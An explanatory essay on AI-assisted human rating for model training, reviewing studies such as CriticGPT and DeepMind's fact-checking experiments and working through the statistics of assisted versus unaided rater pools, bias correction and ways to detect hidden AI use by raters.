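OpenAI tested AI help for raters early on. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques of code. They paid contractors, drawn from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs.

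Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than those working alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they could all easily miss any bug that CriticGPT missed.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it flagged a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6 percent of the answers first called flawless. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues also didn't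 test whether the extra corrections improved the chatbot, and they warned that critics may introduce "new consistent biases in labels".

Newer models find problems that people miss in much harder material. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, some written by the papers' human reviewers and some by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those correct. But 21 percent of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3 percent of pairs from two human reviewers. The study didn't include people with AI help, but it suggests that such people would find more problems and that many of them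 would find the same ones.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. One narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, a mistake that all 12 experts had accepted and the AI caught. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's feedback. However, the researcher who decided the correct scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own combined first scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10, and some of it may be due to practice, since no group rescored the videos without AI.

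The experts' agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance. Dong and colleagues count this as separate evidence that the AI helped, but people who adopt the same mistakes also agree more.

### Which kind of help causes over-reliance

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed comparison of different kinds of help. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Raters recruited on Prolific and an AI that searched the web both judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, a single unaided rater on 75.1 percent and the majority of about five raters on 80.6 percent.

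The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. Taking the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. That figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the 62 percent threshold on the same data.

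They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Accuracy clearly improved, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, only when raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. These raters did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86 percent of the sentences the AI got right, but their overall accuracy was only 69.8 percent. This implies they were right on roughly 45 percent of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided raters. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI.

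Evidence also seems to preserve much of the benefit of pooling raters. In a further round, individual raters with evidence were right on 75.1 percent of the uncertain sentences, and the majority vote of about five raters was right on 84.5 percent, so many of their errors still cancelled out. Five fully independent raters of the same accuracy would have reached about 90 percent. Using these majority votes for the uncertain sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, though some of the raters had practiced in earlier rounds.

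The benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more experienced raters. Unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters worse. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether its assistant helps. It can't count on raters to notice when an assistant is unreliable. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators treated later AI labels the same way whether or not the first three screens of labels had been accurate.

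Another option is to show raters arguments for both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about Covid-19 before and after talking to GPT-4o. With two advisers arguing opposite sides, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With one adviser, assigned a side at random, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. About half the people who started with a correct answer abandoned it when a single adviser argued against it. In Google DeepMind's experiment, showing both sides neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters got two long texts and couldn't ask questions. Rahman's participants could ask questions, but they took about 11 minutes per claim.

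AI can raise raters' average accuracy while making many of their judgments worse. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with invented figures for doctors who use AI to look for cancer. Accuracy rises from 76.5 to 80 percent because the AI corrects 11.5 percent of diagnoses and turns another 8 percent from right to wrong. If all the raters in a pool used the same AI, they would tend to make these new errors on the same items, so a majority vote couldn't correct them.

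### From answer keys to moral verdicts

Fact-checking and code review have right answers, so researchers can tell whether AI assistance makes raters more accurate or just makes them agree with the AI. Jain and colleagues note that there may be no good way to get such answers for moral questions. They also argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

That argument goes too far if it covers every hasty rating, because people can misjudge what they would think after reflection. Some of the gains should carry over to moral rating, since it includes factual work. A rater may overlook a dangerous medical error in a kind-sounding reply, and an AI could point to the passage.

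*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) offers some support. Its AI models found moral language in posts where human annotators had found little or none, and an independent expert agreed with the AI in most of the cases examined. But the expert reviewed posts chosen because the AI had found more than the people did, so the review can't show what the AI missed. Noticing that a post expresses a moral view is also a different task from judging whether the view is right.

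The help that worked best in Google DeepMind's experiment, quoting sources, has no obvious equivalent for moral questions. An AI can quote a source on the vitamin content of strawberries and still leave the rater to judge the claim, but in a family quarrel, the choice of which facts to quote may largely determine the rater's verdict.

A developer could test whether AI help improves moral judgments by having a group of people discuss some cases at length, hear opposing arguments and then give their verdicts without AI. If quick verdicts made with AI help were closer to the group's verdicts than quick unaided ones were, that would be evidence of an improvement.

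### Criteria from people, matching by AI

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, June 2026) proposes a narrower job for the AI. People decide what information matters, and the AI only finds it in the text. Experts read anonymized answers in random order, highlight passages or write notes, and mark each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The AI rewrites the notes in a uniform style and shows which answers would match. The experts can edit the rewritten notes. The AI then checks every answer for every point.

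In the case of the nurse whose friend came to work drunk, raters might decide that a reply must mention the danger to patients and must not tell her to ignore the problem. The AI could then search thousands of replies for these points. It would still make errors that affect the whole dataset, but a person can check a match by reading the passage the AI quotes, which is much easier than checking a moral opinion.

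The experts read AI answers before writing their criteria, so they may forget a consideration that all the answers omit. Writing a first list from the case alone would reduce this risk. Some moral qualities are also hard to list, such as whether a reply gives loyalty and danger the right weight. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no measurements of how well it works.

### Dividing a budget

In the example of the 25 raters, an unaided verdict has an error variance of 1, the AI's answer has one of 0.25, and assisted raters give the AI half the weight. Suppose an unaided verdict costs three units and an assisted one costs one. With a budget of B units, the developer can buy B/3 unaided verdicts or B assisted ones, and the variance of the average is

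unaided: 3/B

assisted: 0.25/B + 0.0625

The two averages are equally precise when B = 2.75/0.0625 = 44. Below 44 units, assisted raters give the more precise average, and above it unaided raters do. The last column of the table shows the result when the developer buys unaided verdicts and adds the AI's own answer once, with the weight of four people, at no extra cost.

| Budget | Unaided raters | Assisted raters | Unaided raters plus the AI's answer once |
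|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 44 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| 75 | 0.04 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.0096 |

Adding the AI's answer once lowers the threshold from 44 units to about 30. For a reward model, the relevant budget is what the developer spends on all cases of the same kind, which will usually far exceed both figures.

The most important assumption is that the AI's error doesn't average out. If only a tenth of its error variance recurred from case to case, the threshold for a set of similar cases with one verdict each would rise from 44 units to about 431. If none of it recurred, assisted raters would be better at any budget. Using several AI systems would reduce the error only a little, because their errors overlap.

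The price ratio is also an assumption. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who saw suggestions took longer than those who didn't. If the two kinds of verdict cost the same, the threshold falls to 12 units. A ratio of three to one is more plausible when unaided work requires a supervised room or recruiting people who don't use AI.

The example also assumes that unaided raters share no errors, but the case for AI help is strongest when they do share them. If their errors had a correlation above 0.083, assisted raters would give the more precise average at every budget. Kohli's estimates for human labels suggest that real pools could easily exceed that level. But the result could reverse if human and AI errors overlapped. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.1, a correlation of just 0.16 between the AI's error and the error people share would make unaided raters better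 again at large budgets.

A developer should ask whether the AI gets the same things wrong as people do. If it catches bugs that experienced programmers miss, its errors are probably quite different from theirs. Nobody has measured how much AI and human errors overlap on moral questions.

### A divided pool

A developer doesn't have to choose one kind of rater for everything. It can have assisted raters judge most items, have unaided raters judge a random sample of the same items, and use the difference to correct the rest:

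corrected average = average of all assisted verdicts + average of (unaided − assisted) in the sample

If assisted raters score replies about privacy half a point higher than unaided raters do, the developer lowers the assisted average by half a point. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) connects this correction to the difference estimators of classical statistics.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best size for the sample when one kind of rating is cheap and the other expensive. In their formula, D is the expected squared difference between the two verdicts on the same item, and V is the variance of the expensive verdicts across items:

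share of items in the sample = √[(cheap price / expensive price) × D / (V − D)]

Suppose the right answers to one kind of case have a variance of 9, so V is 9 + 1 = 10. D is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125, where the terms come from the unaided rater's error, the assisted rater's own error and the AI's error, in that order. The formula gives a share of 22 percent. The table compares three ways to spend 30,000 units on randomly chosen cases, with one verdict of each kind per case.

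| Pool | Verdicts | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| All assisted | 30,000 assisted | 0.0628 |
| All unaided | 10,000 unaided | 0.0010 |
| Divided | 17,900 assisted, 4,000 unaided | 0.0008 |

Nearly all of the divided pool's improvement over the assisted pool comes from including an unaided sample. Its variance is only about a fifth lower than that of an all-unaided pool, though it also covers many more cases. At these prices, the divided pool has no advantage over the all-unaided pool if D is more than a quarter of V. When the right answers hardly differ between cases, the developer should buy only unaided verdicts.

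Each type of question needs its own correction, because an AI that is too strict about privacy and too lenient about family would otherwise seem unbiased. In the example, correcting a type that has fewer than about 20 unaided verdicts adds more error than it removes. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) proposes a rule that divides human labels among tasks by difficulty, importance and cost, and estimates the difficulty as labels arrive. The rule matched the precision of an even division with up to 22.7 percent fewer human labels in one test and 4.5 percent fewer in another.

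The sampling rate can also vary between items. In the more elaborate method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, an item is more likely to go to the expensive rater if the two kinds of rater would probably differ more on it, and above a certain threshold it always does. For rating, that means sending all moral and contested items to unaided raters. Among the remaining items, one with a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times in the correction if selected, which keeps the average unbiased.

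An AI's uncertainty can help identify contested items. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that human raters agreed more with each other when AI ratings clearly distinguished two responses, and suggests using more raters when the ratings don't. But leading models sometimes agree with each other and disagree with most people, so the random sample must include items on which the AI is confident.

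The method corrects averages, so it suits model evaluation better than training. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some fitted models, but only those that meet a mathematical condition, convexity, which neural networks don't. Before training a reward model, a developer could shift the assisted scores for each type of question by the measured difference, though this wouldn't correct individual verdicts.

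The correction also treats the unaided average as the right answer. On code, it would pull the results back toward the judgments of people who missed the bugs, undoing the benefit of AI help. For items that can be checked, the developer should have experts examine a sample of the disagreements and correct toward their findings. On moral questions, correcting toward unaided verdicts makes sense if the developer wants to know what people think without AI advice on the case.

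### Combining the measures

Several measures fail for the same reason, so combining them adds little protection. The table lists some common weak points and the measures that help with them.

| Weak point | Measures it defeats | Measures that help |
|---|---|---|
| A phone beside the computer | Paste blocks, page logs, screen capture, locked-down browsers | Label scores, supervised work |
| Fear of punishment for admitting AI use | Self-reports | Full pay for disclosed use, randomized response |
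| AI output on the rating page | Bans on chatbots, recruiting non-users | Asking for a verdict first |
| Honest agreement with the AI | Label scores | Retesting the same rater under supervision |
| AI influence from outside work | Bans, logs, supervised rooms, asking for a verdict first | Recruiting people with little AI exposure |

Some measures also weaken each other, since a strict ban discourages disclosure and an approved assistant encourages AI use.

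A divided pool makes strict measures more affordable, because the developer needs them only for the unaided sample. Supervising 4,000 verdicts costs much less than 22,000. The other raters can use AI openly, so any loss of quality from banning it affects fewer items. But the unaided sample has to be free of hidden AI use. If 30 percent of its verdicts secretly relied on the same AI, the correction would leave a shared error variance of 0.0056, seven times the divided pool's total in the table. At 5 percent, it would leave only 0.00016.

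The same sample can also serve as the reference panel for monitoring, if its members rate the reserve cases too. This saves money but makes both measures depend on the same people. If those people have absorbed a chatbot's views at home, the correction will be too small and monitoring will underestimate the chatbot's influence. Comparing the two results won't reveal either error.
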